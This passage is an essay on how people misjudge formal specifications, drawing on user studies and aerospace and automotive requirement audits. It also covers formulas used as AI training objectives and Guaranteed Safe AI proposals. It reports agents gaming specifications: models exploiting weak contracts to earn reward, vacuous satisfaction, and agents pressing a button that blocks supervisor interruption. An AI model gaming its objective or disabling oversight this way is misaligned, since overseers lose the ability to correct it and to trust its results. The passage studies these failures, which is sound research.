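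But clips can expose mistakes that a formula hides. One menu option is meant to find clips in which the agent stays behind another car throughout. For a move from lane 1 to lane 4, its formula is

(lane1 ∧ behind) ∧ X(behind U lane4).

Under the standard definition of U, the agent need not be behind a car in the state where it reaches lane 4. The paper's printed definition is nonstandard and does require this. Few users would spot the problem in the formula, but anyone watching the clip could see that the other car was gone.

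### Programmers, packers and human-robot teams

More recent work suggests that the approval bias extends beyond STL and novices. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each saw ten functions, each paired with a language model's statement about what the function must return. The programmers recognized 74% of the correct statements but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Experience did not predict accuracy.

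English explanations of the statements did not help overall. When an explanation left out a condition, programmers were less accurate than with a complete explanation and more confident than with no explanation. Showing an owner a paraphrase in place of a formula may carry the same risk. However, the statements were about single function calls, so the percentages may not apply to temporal logic.

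The results also cast doubt on using ratings to measure quality. In *SpecSyn* (2026), programmers rated generated program specifications about the same as the reference ones. The generated specifications may have been equally good, or the raters may not have noticed what was wrong with them.

Evidence from people who work with robots is scarcer. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) develops formal requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed, and those people have a stake in what the requirements permit. But the experiments described above all put one person in front of a screen, with an agent they had never worked with. They did not test whether a patient or carer could tell a right requirement from a wrong one.

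*Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (Cuellar, Siu and Shah, 2025) reports a study in which 35 people saw eight packed boxes that followed 12 spatial rules. Participants packed eight boxes in the same way on a screen, described the pattern in English, and then wrote it in a formal language for spatial relations that they had just learned. Software inferred a specification from the boxes they packed. On average, a rule appeared in 92% of the inferred specifications, 61% of the English descriptions and 28% of the formal specifications people wrote.

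The comparison favours demonstrations because someone who copies an example closely can reproduce a rule without noticing it. In the last step, which is more relevant to approval, software packed one new box according to each participant's own formal specification and another according to the inferred one. Participants tended to agree that the second box matched their pattern and to disagree that the first did. They could see the fault in the specification they had just written once they saw the box it produced.

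### What a signature is worth

An approval is evidence that a specification is correct to the extent that reviewers approve correct specifications more often than incorrect ones. The programmers Kaufman and colleagues tested approved 74% of correct statements and 51% of incorrect ones. If an owner approved specifications at the same rates, an approval would raise the chance that a specification is correct from 50% to 59%, or from 90% to 93%. With the 65% accuracy from Hurley and colleagues' study, assuming it applies equally to valid and invalid specifications, an approval would raise the chance from 50% to 65%, or from 90% to 94%.

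A signature on a formula is weak evidence that the formula is right, though it may record who accepted responsibility. A second signature adds less evidence than the first because reviewers tend to miss the same faults. Only 10% of the programmers who saw one of the incorrect statements recognized it as wrong, so a committee could easily have approved it.

An objection is more useful than an approval, especially if it includes an example run. Software can check whether the specification permits that run. If it does, someone must still decide whether the run is acceptable, and the owner is well placed to do so.

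### Asking a better question

The owner has to imagine every run that a specification permits in order to approve it. It is easier to show the owner particular runs and ask which ones are unacceptable. PICK's users ended up with the right formula this way only 56% of the time, but they knew no LTL and never had to read a formula.

The difficulty is then finding the runs that matter. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software look for edge cases, which meet the specification but might violate the intent. STL can score the margin by which a run satisfies a formula, so a tool could show the runs that only just satisfy it. But the score reflects only what the formula covers. In the corridor example, walking up to the red player after step 10 doesn't lower the score, so this method could miss the fatal run.

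Siu and colleagues recommend asking people which of several specifications is right, instead of whether a particular one is. Comparing two specifications would expose the error here. If the alternative extends the first constraint to step 30, a solver can produce a run that only the original allows, such as the one in which the robot walks into the red player's reach at step 13. The reviewer then only has to object to that run, without having to think of it first.

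Tools should ask people to clarify vague or ambiguous requirements before generating a formula, as the tool in *ClarifySTL* (2026) does. When ten experienced STL users answered its questions, the formulas generated from two people's answers about the same requirement matched 87.2% of the time. This shows that they interpreted the requirements consistently, but they may still have misunderstood what the original writers wanted.

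For the delivery robot, the owner could sign a list of decisions about runs instead of the formula G(low → F dock):

- The battery is low at nine in the morning and the robot docks at five in the afternoon. Is that acceptable?
- The robot docks for one second and leaves with its battery still low. Is that acceptable?
- The battery never runs low and the robot never docks. Is that acceptable?

The formula permits all three, so it needs to change if the owner rejects any of them. The list also records what the owner considered, which a signature under a formula does not.

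A project can measure how reliable its approvals are by mixing in a few specifications with known faults, such as a missing G or a deadline that expires too early. If the reviewers approve most of those, their approval of the real specification should be treated as weak evidence that it is correct.

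## Auditing specifications in hardware, avionics and spaceflight projects

Engineers on aircraft and car projects have more help than the participants in those experiments. Colleagues review the requirements, and software checks the formulas against each other or against a model of the system. Reports from such projects show which faults survive review. It is harder to tell from them how many formulas were wrong, because a check can also fail when the formula is right and the model is faulty.

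### Flight guidance at Rockwell Collins

A flight guidance system compares an aircraft's position, speed and attitude with the desired values and computes steering commands for the pilot's display and the autopilot. In *Proving the Shalls*, Miller, Tribble and colleagues examined the logic that decides which mode is active, using a realistic example rather than a product in service. They wrote the requirements as English "shall" sentences, built a model about 160 pages long, and translated all 281 requirements into CTL by hand. A model checker could then test them all in under an hour.

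One requirement was that if Heading Select mode is not selected, pressing the HDG switch selects it. In LTL, this would be

G(¬heading → X(press → heading)).

The model checker found two ways to violate the requirement. The pilot might press the switch at the same moment as a more urgent event, which the system handles instead. Also, the aircraft carries two copies of the system, and the inactive one ignores the switch. If *active* means that this copy is in charge and *urgent* that a higher-priority event occurs, the two cases correspond to the traces {active} {active, press, urgent} and {} {press}. Both are acceptable runs, so the team added the exceptions to the English. The repaired formula is

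G(¬heading → X((press ∧ active ∧ ¬urgent) → heading)).

The team also had to define which events count as more urgent. If the definition included too many events, the system could ignore the switch when it shouldn't and still satisfy the formula.

Other counterexamples exposed faults in the model that simulation had missed. Up to 21 relevant inputs could change in the same step, and some combinations led to an unsafe state. The team fixed this by giving the events an order of priority.

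A talk of the same title by Miller (2004) gives a rough breakdown in which some of the errors were in the model, but most were incorrect "shalls".

### Ten Lockheed Martin problems

To test verification tools, Lockheed Martin published ten models, mostly of flight control components, with requirements written in English. In *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges*, Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues (2020) translated the requirements into FRETish and checked them against the models. They formalized 69 of the 74 requirements. Two of the other five were so unclear that the team could not interpret them even with a control engineer's help. The team analysed 64 requirements with the model checker Kind 2, and found that 23 held, 23 failed and 18 remained undecided.

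Some of the 23 failures may be false alarms rather than signs of faulty requirements. Six of them came from one model, for which the team analysed seven requirements. The team had replaced the cosine function in that model with an arbitrary value between −1 and 1, and Kind 2 returned a counterexample in which cos(0) = 0.

Another failure came from a real conflict between two requirements. One required an autopilot to go from its transition state to standby when the pilot is in control. The other required it to go from the transition state to nominal operation when the system is supported and the sensor data are good. If all these conditions held at once, the autopilot would have to be in both states. The team added "and the pilot is not in control" to the second requirement, which then held.

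A third case shows how a repair can go wrong. When an autopilot's roll hold mode engages with the aircraft banked by more than 30 degrees, the autopilot should hold 30 degrees in the same direction. Let *hold* mean that the mode is on, *steep* that the bank exceeds 30 degrees, and *limit* that the angle to be held is 30 degrees in the right direction. The team's second attempt amounts to

G((hold ∧ steep) → limit).

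This is too strong because it applies throughout the mode. It rejects {hold} {hold, steep}, in which the aircraft banks steeply only after the mode engages. The third attempt applies only in the first state of the mode:

(hold → (steep → limit)) ∧ G((¬hold ∧ X hold) → X(steep → limit)).

The model violated this version. In the counterexample, the bank angle was 0 degrees just before the mode engaged and −90 degrees when it engaged. The autopilot held 0 degrees instead of −30 because the model stores the angle from the step before engagement. Mavridou and colleagues believe the model is incomplete or wrong. But they also wrote a fourth version, which requires the held angle to equal the previous bank angle, and the model satisfied it.

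The fourth version describes the model's behaviour instead of the English requirement. It would accept an autopilot that engages during a steady 60-degree bank and holds 60 degrees. Language models made the same kind of error when they copied a faulty program's behaviour into its specification.

### Timing conflicts at Bosch

Post and Hoenicke (2012), in *Formalization and Analysis of Real-Time Requirements*, analysed 497 requirements, in 16 sets, from Bosch car projects. Although the requirements had been through extensive reviews, the analysis found eight errors: timing conflicts in seven sets and a vacuous requirement in one. The tool ran out of memory on two other sets.

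A timing conflict occurs when a run obeys every requirement up to some point and then cannot continue without breaking one. In an example from the paper, infrared lamps must come on within 10 seconds of the start of a test signal, but must also stay off for at least 6 seconds after the signal ends. If the signal lasts from second 4 to second 10, the lamps must be on by second 14 but must stay off until second 16. A short enough signal causes no conflict, so the requirements can be satisfied together, and tests with short signals would not reveal the problem.

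The vacuous requirement was for a process called regeneration to start within one time unit when the accelerator pedal is at 0 and the brake is on. Another requirement gave the pedal's range as "between 0 and 100", which someone had formalized as

G(0 < pedal ∧ pedal < 100).

Under this formula, the pedal is never at 0, so the regeneration requirement never applies. The team changed the English to include both endpoints and replaced < with ≤.

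*Scalable Analysis of Real-Time Requirements* (Langenfeld, Dietsch and colleagues, 2019) applied a faster tool to ten larger sets of requirements, 1,833 in total. The tool reported about 310 problems, 100 of them classed as major, in requirements that people had already reviewed several times. These figures don't give an error rate, because one faulty requirement can conflict with many others. For example, one set of 100 requirements had 109 timing conflicts.

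### Errors in the English, the translation and the model

The reports often count these errors together, but they need different repairs.

| Source of the error | Example | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| English requirements | Two autopilot rules apply at once | A programmer follows only the second rule, and the autopilot enters nominal operation while the pilot is in control |
| Ambiguous English | Pedal range "between 0 and 100" | The regeneration requirement never applies |
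| Translation | The roll hold formula applies throughout the mode | The verifier rejects a correct autopilot |
| System model | Several inputs change in one step | No mode is active when one must be |
| Approximation for the checker | cos(0) = 0 | Engineers look for a fault that doesn't exist |

Mendoza and colleagues distinguish ambiguity in the English from errors in the translation. They call a requirement ambiguous if experts find several non-equivalent specifications plausible, and a specification erroneous if no expert would find it plausible. One requirement in their tests of ARTEMIS, to "latch an autopilot pullup", comes from the Lockheed set. It doesn't specify when the pullup must start or how long it must last, so two different formulas could both be reasonable translations.

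The clearest breakdown comes from the 2019 Bosch study, where nearly 70% of the findings, including questions and typos, led to a change in the English requirements, even though these had already been through several reviews. The rest led to a change in the formalization.

### Why weak properties are undercounted

As with the delivery robot's formulas, a property that is too strong tends to fail and get noticed, while one that is too weak passes. Consistent with this, the published repairs weakened both the Heading Select requirement and the autopilot requirement.

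Mavridou and colleagues sometimes investigate a failure by weakening the property. They add conditions to the left side of an implication and check whether the weaker property holds. This helps locate the cause, but if an engineer keeps the weaker version, the specification permits more behaviour. After an ordinary proof succeeds, the engineer has no prompt to try a stronger property.

The Bosch checks have a similar bias. Consistency and timing checks find requirements that together demand too much, while vacuity checks find requirements that have no effect. Vacuity accounted for one of the eight errors in the first study and nine of the 309 problems listed in the second. IBM's hardware team, by contrast, reported that about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in first runs. Post and Hoenicke suspect that manual reviews had already removed most of the vacuous requirements from their sample.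 They add that other kinds of checks might reveal more errors.

People reviewing English requirements find a different mix of faults. In *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime*, Langenfeld, Post and Podelski classified 588 defects in the system requirements for a Bosch voltage converter. Reviewers found 509 of them, and the other 79 were found later in development. Incorrect and incomplete requirements made up 61% of the defects, and inconsistent ones only 5%. By contrast, about 97% of the problems in the 2019 tool results were timing conflicts.

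The projects and their methods of detecting defects both differ. Langenfeld and colleagues note that a class of defect that seems rare may really be rare or may just be hard to detect. Incomplete requirements alone made up 26% of the converter's defects. If a requirement omits an obligation, a faithful translation gives a formula that is too weak, and a consistency check would not detect the omission.

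Engineers tend to discover weak specifications when they run a new kind of check. After the flight guidance model had passed its safety checks, Miller and colleagues used a theorem prover to test whether the system ever ignores a pilot's input. They found that the flight director switch does nothing during an overspeed condition if the guidance cues are already on. In the Lockheed study, an extra check showed that one autopilot mode was unreachable, so any property that applied only in that mode held trivially.

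Auditors could get a fairer count by randomly sampling properties that passed verification and looking for unacceptable runs that each one permits. The published failures can't replace such a sample because they come from properties that had already failed verification.

### How engineers' errors differ from survey errors

The project reports don't give an error rate comparable to those from the LTL surveys, but they suggest that engineers make different kinds of error.

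A missing G was the most common error when survey participants wrote formulas, but it hardly appears in the project reports. The notation may have prevented it. Bosch's sentence patterns include "it is always the case that", and about three-quarters of the Lockheed formalizations used FRET's plain "always" template. All the flight guidance requirements fitted two forms, one that constrains every state and one that constrains every state and its successors. Neither form needs U or F, so the people writing these requirements had little opportunity to confuse U with W.

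Their difficulties were more often with exceptions, simultaneous events and boundary values. Few of these problems can arise in a one-sentence exercise about three lights. Real requirements can also be vague in ways that the survey prompts were not. For example, the voltage converter's requirements used the word "average" without specifying which samples to include.

Misunderstandings about triggers occur in both settings. The Lockheed team included developers of FRET, yet their first version of the roll hold requirement used `if`, which in FRETish makes a requirement apply only when a condition becomes true. They wanted the requirement to apply whenever the condition was true, and they noticed the difference in FRET's simulator. The mistake would have been harder to find without the simulator. One template they used for other requirements expands into a formula more than ten lines long,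 which few people could check by eye.

### Is specification the main bottleneck?

Rozier (2016) calls specification arguably the biggest bottleneck in formal methods and autonomous systems. In one NASA study of automated air traffic control, people spent over 100 hours preparing the inputs, while model checking took less than 10 hours. A follow-on study comparing many possible designs required over 1,000 person-hours of preparation for 1,620 model-checking runs, which averaged about five minutes each.

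These figures combine two inputs, the specification and the system model. Rozier recognizes this and expects synthesis to reduce the work of building models, which would leave the specification as the main obstacle. Synthesis has since improved, as GPT-5.5's results showed, but a synthesis tool still needs a formula.

In the flight guidance project, by contrast, the model took several weeks to build, even though the team knew the subject well. Most requirements took only a few minutes each to translate. At five minutes each, 281 translations would take about 23 hours. Post and Hoenicke needed two to three minutes per requirement at Bosch and spent most of that time understanding the English.

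Verification can be an obstacle even after requirements have been formalized. *Flight Guidance System Validation Using SPIN* describes a specification with too many states for an exhaustive search, so the analysts could only run a partial one. In the Lockheed study, the team left five requirements unformalized, but Kind 2 returned no verdict on 23 of the 69 they formalized.

Engineers can also use methods that need less specification. Fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs, does not require a full set of formal specifications, according to an article in *Communications of the ACM*. But engineers who work without formal properties can miss errors. Rockwell Collins' *Lessons from Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* (2012) compares two teams that examined the flight control software of an uncrewed Lockheed Martin aircraft. The model-checking team found 12 errors using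 62 properties and 40% of the total effort, while the testing team used the other 60% and found none.

The evidence against Rozier's claim mostly concerns how long it takes to write a formula, which can be much less time than it takes to get the requirements right. One set of ten requirements from Bosch took 28 minutes to formalize, but to remove its timing conflicts, the team then had to delete two requirements, change five and add seven.

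## Relying on a formal specification as an AI system's objective

The engineers in those projects mostly checked systems that someone had already designed. A wrong formula could mislead them, but it didn't change how the system behaved. When an agent learns its behaviour from a formula, a mistake in the formula can cause the agent to behave wrongly.

### What changes when an agent optimizes the formula

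Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Suppose the delivery robot earns one point for each run that satisfies its formula and nothing for other runs, and the author has left out the G:

low → F dock.

If the robot starts with a charged battery, it earns its point for the trace {} {low} {dock}, but also for {} {low}, which leaves it stranded. If it also loses a little reward for each move, it does best by never docking. A verifier would have accepted the same faulty formula, but a robot programmed to dock would still have docked.

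Training on the faulty formula can also produce a robot that behaves well. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) considers pairs of formulas in which one implies the other. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) that always satisfies the stronger formula earns the maximum reward under both. Since G(low → F dock) implies low → F dock, a robot trained on the second formula may learn to dock every time low is true. It may also learn not to, because both policies earn the same reward. An engineer who watches a few good runs could wrongly conclude that the formula is right.

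Adding rewards for progress doesn't necessarily remove this problem. A single point at the end of a run is hard to learn from, so researchers often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called shaping. In Bacchiani's version, each step adds the change in a score Φ that reflects how close the run is to satisfying the formula. Over a run of H steps, these changes add up to Φ(H) − Φ(0), because the intermediate values cancel. The agent can't influence Φ(0), and Φ(H) depends only on whether the run satisfied the formula. This shaping can speed up learning, but it doesn't change which policies are best.

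The correct formula, G(low → F dock), has a loophole too. If only movement drains the battery, a robot that never moves never runs low, so it satisfies the formula without docking. The owner could add F deliver, which requires a delivery in every run, but a robot that makes one short trip and then stops might still never run low. Each formula added to close a loophole could also be wrong.

### Published cases

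Clear cases of a trained agent exploiting a mistake in a temporal formula are hard to find, perhaps partly because researchers rarely look for them. According to Bacchiani, researchers who train agents with temporal logic mainly study whether a method improves results such as satisfaction, reward or learning speed.

Bacchiani's own experiments come closest. In one, an agent crosses a frozen lake to a goal without falling into a hole. An optional square, *act*, creates an obligation to visit another square, *reset*:

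F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset).

The agent can reach the goal in eight moves either by visiting both squares or by avoiding *act*, which satisfies the last part of the formula vacuously. Bacchiani trained 50 agents with each of three kinds of reward and compared each agent with others that performed equally well. Agents that earned reward only for satisfying the formula were on average 24 percentage points more likely to satisfy the last part vacuously. Agents trained with shaping were 17 points less likely to do so.

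In a taxi game, the formula required the agent to visit a maintenance location after a maintenance warning. Every trained agent avoided triggering the warning, so none showed how it would respond to one.

These agents did not necessarily exploit a mistake. Bacchiani wrote the formulas for the audit, and a taxi's owner may want it to avoid a maintenance warning. A delivery robot's owner would be happy for it to save energy, but not by standing still. Bacchiani recommends testing agents in situations that force the trigger to occur.

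A clearer case comes from synthesis, where software computes a strategy instead of learning one. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, describe two robots in a maze of six cells. The first must keep visiting the upper-left and lower-right corners, on the assumption that the second keeps visiting the other two:

(G F other_lower_left ∧ G F other_upper_right) → (G F upper_left ∧ G F lower_right).

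The designer wanted the robots to take turns in the middle. The synthesis tool slugs produced a strategy in which the first robot waits for the second to move up, then parks in the lower-left corner forever. The second robot can no longer reach that corner, so the assumption is false, which makes the formula true.

Majumdar and colleagues report that synthesis tools regularly produce such strategies. To avoid this, they propose an algorithm whose strategies always leave the second robot some way to reach its corners. The specification's author can't express this condition by writing a better LTL formula, because an LTL formula is evaluated on each trace separately and the condition depends on which other traces remain possible.

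Language models trained to write verified programs give further evidence, though their specifications are contracts for single programs, not temporal formulas. Tan (2026) rewarded models when a verifier confirmed that their program met its contract, as reported in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*. The reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to satisfy weak contracts without solving the intended problems. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks, further training raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

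A model that also writes the specification can create loopholes in it. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model rewarded for verified specifications wrote weak ones that passed trivially, so its developers added a reward for logically stronger specifications. *SpecRL* (2026) describes a blunter safeguard, which gives no reward to a specification whose postcondition is just "true" or whose precondition is "false".

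### How errors add up

A realistic objective needs several formulas. If each of the *n* formulas is right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, all of them are right with probability *pⁿ*.

| Chance that each formula is right | Chance that all ten are right, if errors are independent | Possible range if they are not |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 3.7% | 0% to 72% |
| 95% | 60% | 50% to 95% |
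| 99% | 90% | 90% to 99% |

The 72% comes from the researchers in the first LTL survey. It isn't an estimate for working engineers, because the researchers had no solver and the prompts had already caused trouble. Its confidence interval runs from 60% to 82%, which would put the chance that all ten formulas are right between 0.6% and 14%.

Errors are also unlikely to be independent. Someone who thinks that U doesn't require the awaited event will probably make the same mistake in every formula that needs U. In the extreme case, 72% of authors get all ten formulas right and the rest get all ten wrong, which gives the upper end of the range in the table. The lower end applies if the errors overlap as little as possible.

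Correlated errors make a specification more likely to be entirely correct, but they also make a backup rule more likely to fail along with the rule it backs up. If an author writes two rules against the same accident, and each has a 28% chance of being wrong, both will be wrong about 8% of the time when the errors are independent, but 28% of the time when one misconception causes both.

Many errors do no harm. Writing charge U full instead of charge W full makes no difference if the battery always fills, and one formula may rule out behavior that another wrongly allows. If only one error in ten mattered, the chance of having no harmful error in ten formulas would rise from 3.7% to 75%, again assuming independence. But the share of harmful errors depends on how the formula is used. A fixed design may never produce the behavior that a faulty formula allows, while an agent searching for the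 easiest way to satisfy the formula may find it.

### What Guaranteed Safe AI asks people to specify

Some researchers want to make formal specifications central to AI safety. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of safety-critical AI provide a quantitative guarantee with three parts:

- **A world model** describes how the AI system affects its surroundings.
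- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable. It could be a temporal logic formula, a limit on the probability of some outcome, or a comparison with what would have happened otherwise.
- **A verifier** proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

They rank ways of obtaining a safety specification by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Above level 0, which has no specification, the levels are:

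| Level | Specification | What people would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human judges rely on their intuitions | The judgments |
| 2 | Ordinary language that an AI system interprets | The wording and the system's interpretation of it |
| 3 | Hand-written formulas for limited safety properties | The formulas |
| 4 | Logic with neural networks that recognize concepts such as "person" | The formulas and what the networks recognize |
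| 5 | Parts written by AI, all of which people audit | Each part and how the parts combine |
| 6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive safety properties | A much larger set of formulas |
| 7 | Everything that people might want, in every context | Everything |

The delivery robot's formulas belong at level 3. The ranking doesn't reflect how likely authors are to succeed, and the higher levels require far more of them.

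Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications are increasingly difficult to write for systems that work in open-ended settings, though they consider the task routine for automated controllers. For example, a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice needs a definition of harm. A measurable substitute may track harm well in normal use but stop doing so once a system optimizes for it, which is known as Goodhart's law. The specification may therefore need to be highly accurate, especially for a system that is good at planning.

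They also require that a system can satisfy its specification completely, so that it gains nothing by doing more. This rules out objectives such as delivering as many parcels as possible. But Bacchiani's result shows that the system is then indifferent between all the policies that fully satisfy the specification, including ones the specification's author would reject.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several ways to make the authors' task easier:

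- Authors can write conservative rules that are stricter than safety requires. For the robot, "never hurt anyone" might become "always move slowly near people", G(near → slow). This rule may slow the robot unnecessarily, but it is much easier to define. It still needs its G.
- Authors can specify the whole system instead of its parts. It is easier to define a collision between cars than to define what it means for a neural network to recognize a pedestrian correctly.
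- Developers can start with narrow products, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens.
- AI systems can propose specifications, criticize them, and find cases where two candidates differ.

The framework can also allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for *n* steps should be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1%, the bound is about 37% for 1,000 steps. "Safe" here means that the policy meets the specification as written, so the bound doesn't account for a formula that fails to match its author's intent.

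### From gatekeepers to tools for authors

ARIA, a British government research funding agency, has built a programme around these ideas. In its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified "gatekeeper". The current version, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), explains why that plan changed. International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. AI had also advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialized AI models to building general tools for modelling and proof.

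Ammann expects that as AI makes proof easier, trust will depend more on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme is therefore funding tools that help people state their goals, write specifications with AI and examine edge cases. It also plans monitors that check whether a running system still matches its model. These are plans, and the thesis reports no test of whether people find more errors with such tools.

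In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple argues that an AI system would find feedback from a proof checker much harder to exploit than feedback from tests, because a proof has to cover every case. That is true of the program, but the system can still exploit a weak specification. Tan's models were rewarded by a verifier that covered every case, and they exploited the contracts instead.

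### The critics and the replies

Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the three-part design only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort on listing specific threats and dealing with them directly.

Andrew Dickson argues at greater length in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof applies only to a simplified model, so even a perfect proof about a Mars lander's software doesn't guarantee a safe landing. He accepts that AI will help with proofs, but thinks that modelling and specification are harder, and that if they require superintelligent AI, the help will arrive too late.

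*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* offers four main replies about specifications. The first is that specification writers don't need to formalize everything people value. They can specify which states a system must avoid in one setting and describe its task separately. The post accepts that this approach won't work for chatbots and recommends it for areas such as power grids and supply chains.

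Using narrow constraints answers the objection that nobody can define harm in general, but those constraints can still be wrong. In the capture-the-flag experiment, the specifications covered a small grid with opponents who never moved, and people still approved many that allowed their team to lose.

The second reply is that a backup controller can reduce what needs to be proved. An advanced controller runs the system only while a simpler one could still bring it back to safety. The delivery robot, for example, can go anywhere from which the backup could still reach the dock on the remaining charge. The verifier then needs to check only a few steps ahead. But someone must still specify which states count as safe, and an error in that specification affects both controllers.

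The third reply is that AI can look for surprising consequences and counterexamples. The best evidence for this comes from ordinary programming. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes TiCoder, which asks users about test cases on which several AI-written programs disagree. In a study with 15 professional developers, the tool raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. This is a larger gain than PICK achieved with LTL, but the study was small and used benchmark problems. A sample input with its expected output is also easier to judge than a robot's behaviour over time.

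The last reply is that most approaches to AI safety face a gap between intent and specification, and a formal specification is at least explicit, so many people can inspect it. However, more reviewers help only if they notice different faults. If three reviews each catch 60% of the faults, about 6% get through when the reviews are independent, but 40% get through when they all catch the same faults. Software checks and run-time monitors may add more than another human reviewer because they lack reviewers' tendency to approve. But a monitor that checks the wrong formula will miss the same failures as the verifier.

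The disagreement is partly about what the guarantee is for. A proof that a power grid's controller stays within stated limits is useful even if the limits don't cover everything. The critics' objection is strongest when someone presents such a proof as evidence that a general-purpose AI system is safe.

### Hand-written reward functions

Designers who don't train an agent on a formula often write a reward function by hand instead, which gives points for some events and takes them away for others. They make similar mistakes. According to *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), a designer pictures particular training situations and chooses a reward that works in those, but the same reward can lead to bad behaviour in a new situation. The paper proposes that the agent treat the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted and act cautiously where that evidence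 is weak.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined how experts designed rewards in ten publications on self-driving cars. Eight teams described their process, and all eight had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably. This tends to produce a reward that fits the situations the team tested. The paper doesn't provide an error rate to compare with those in the LTL surveys, and there seems to be no experiment in which people wrote both a reward function and a formula for the same task.

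Bacchiani's audit compares agents trained with a hand-written reward to agents trained with rewards based on a formal specification. In one game, from a set built to expose badly specified objectives, the agent can press a button that stops a supervisor from interrupting it. With the hand-written reward, agents pressed the button in 47 of 50 training runs. With rewards based on F goal ∧ G ¬button_pressed, they avoided it in all 50. But whoever wrote the formula already knew about the button. Someone who hadn't thought of it would have written only F goal, which allows the agent to press it.

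The two kinds of objective also lead to different mistakes. Suppose the delivery robot earns 10 points each time it docks with a low battery. It could earn more by repeatedly running its battery down and returning to the dock. G(low → F dock) gives it no reason to do this, because extra visits earn nothing. But prompt and late docking both satisfy this formula, whereas a reward function can easily favour docking sooner.

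Supporters of temporal logic often argue that it makes objectives easier to state. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023) describes LTL as a simpler way to specify tasks that are hard to express as rewards. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017) also finds LTL natural for such tasks, but calls it "too unforgiving" for learning. No fixed number of trials can distinguish a policy that always satisfies a formula from one that fails extremely rarely. The GLTL paper therefore combines LTL with features of reward functions, which reintroduces some numerical values.

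### Are formulas easier to audit?

Formulas are easier for software to audit. A program can decide whether a trace satisfies a formula without knowing anything else about the agent, and it can find traces that satisfy one candidate formula but not another.

The effect of a reward function also depends on how long a run lasts and how much the agent discounts later rewards. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%, then 10 points for docking in 20 steps are worth 1.2 points now, and the robot may prefer 2 points for a quick delivery. Of the ten publications reviewed in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, only one fully described the reward function, the discounting, the conditions that end a run and the length of a time step, so an auditor would have had to ask the other nine papers' authors for the missing details.

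Some tools can audit reward functions. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) presents a method for finding test situations likely to expose a flaw. In one, a self-driving car crashed on an almost empty road with two other vehicles, although a simple measure of difficulty had rated such roads as easy. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward function matches a person's preferences between sets of runs. The paper warns that the result can mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes. Trace-based tools for LTL have the same weakness.

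Without such tools, there is little reason to think that formulas are easier to audit than reward functions. Reviewers of STL specifications often missed faults, and nobody has shown whether they would do better or worse with a reward function.

### When proof becomes cheap

On November 20, 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). People can trust the result without reading the whole proof, but they have to check that the final theorem and the definitions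 it uses state the Riemann hypothesis.

A small slip in the statement could make a proof worthless. The hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it excludes a known set of "trivial" zeros. A version that omitted this exclusion would be false, so failing to prove it might alert the author to the mistake. A version with an assumption that nothing can satisfy would be easy to prove, but the proof would establish nothing about the function.

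Mathematicians have studied this hypothesis since 1859 and agree on what it means. Stating a theorem formally can still be slow. Tan reports that expert mathematicians in another Lean project, the Liquid Tensor Experiment, needed a month just to translate the statement of one key theorem.

Specifications for software and robots rarely have such an agreed meaning to check against. Lahiri gives the example of a specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong", for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and ruled out duplicates, but didn't require the result to include every shared element. A program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it. Software found the gap by changing the expected outputs of test cases and checking whether the specification rejected the changed outputs. But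 someone first had to supply the correct outputs, and for a new requirement, only the person who wants the program can confirm what those are.
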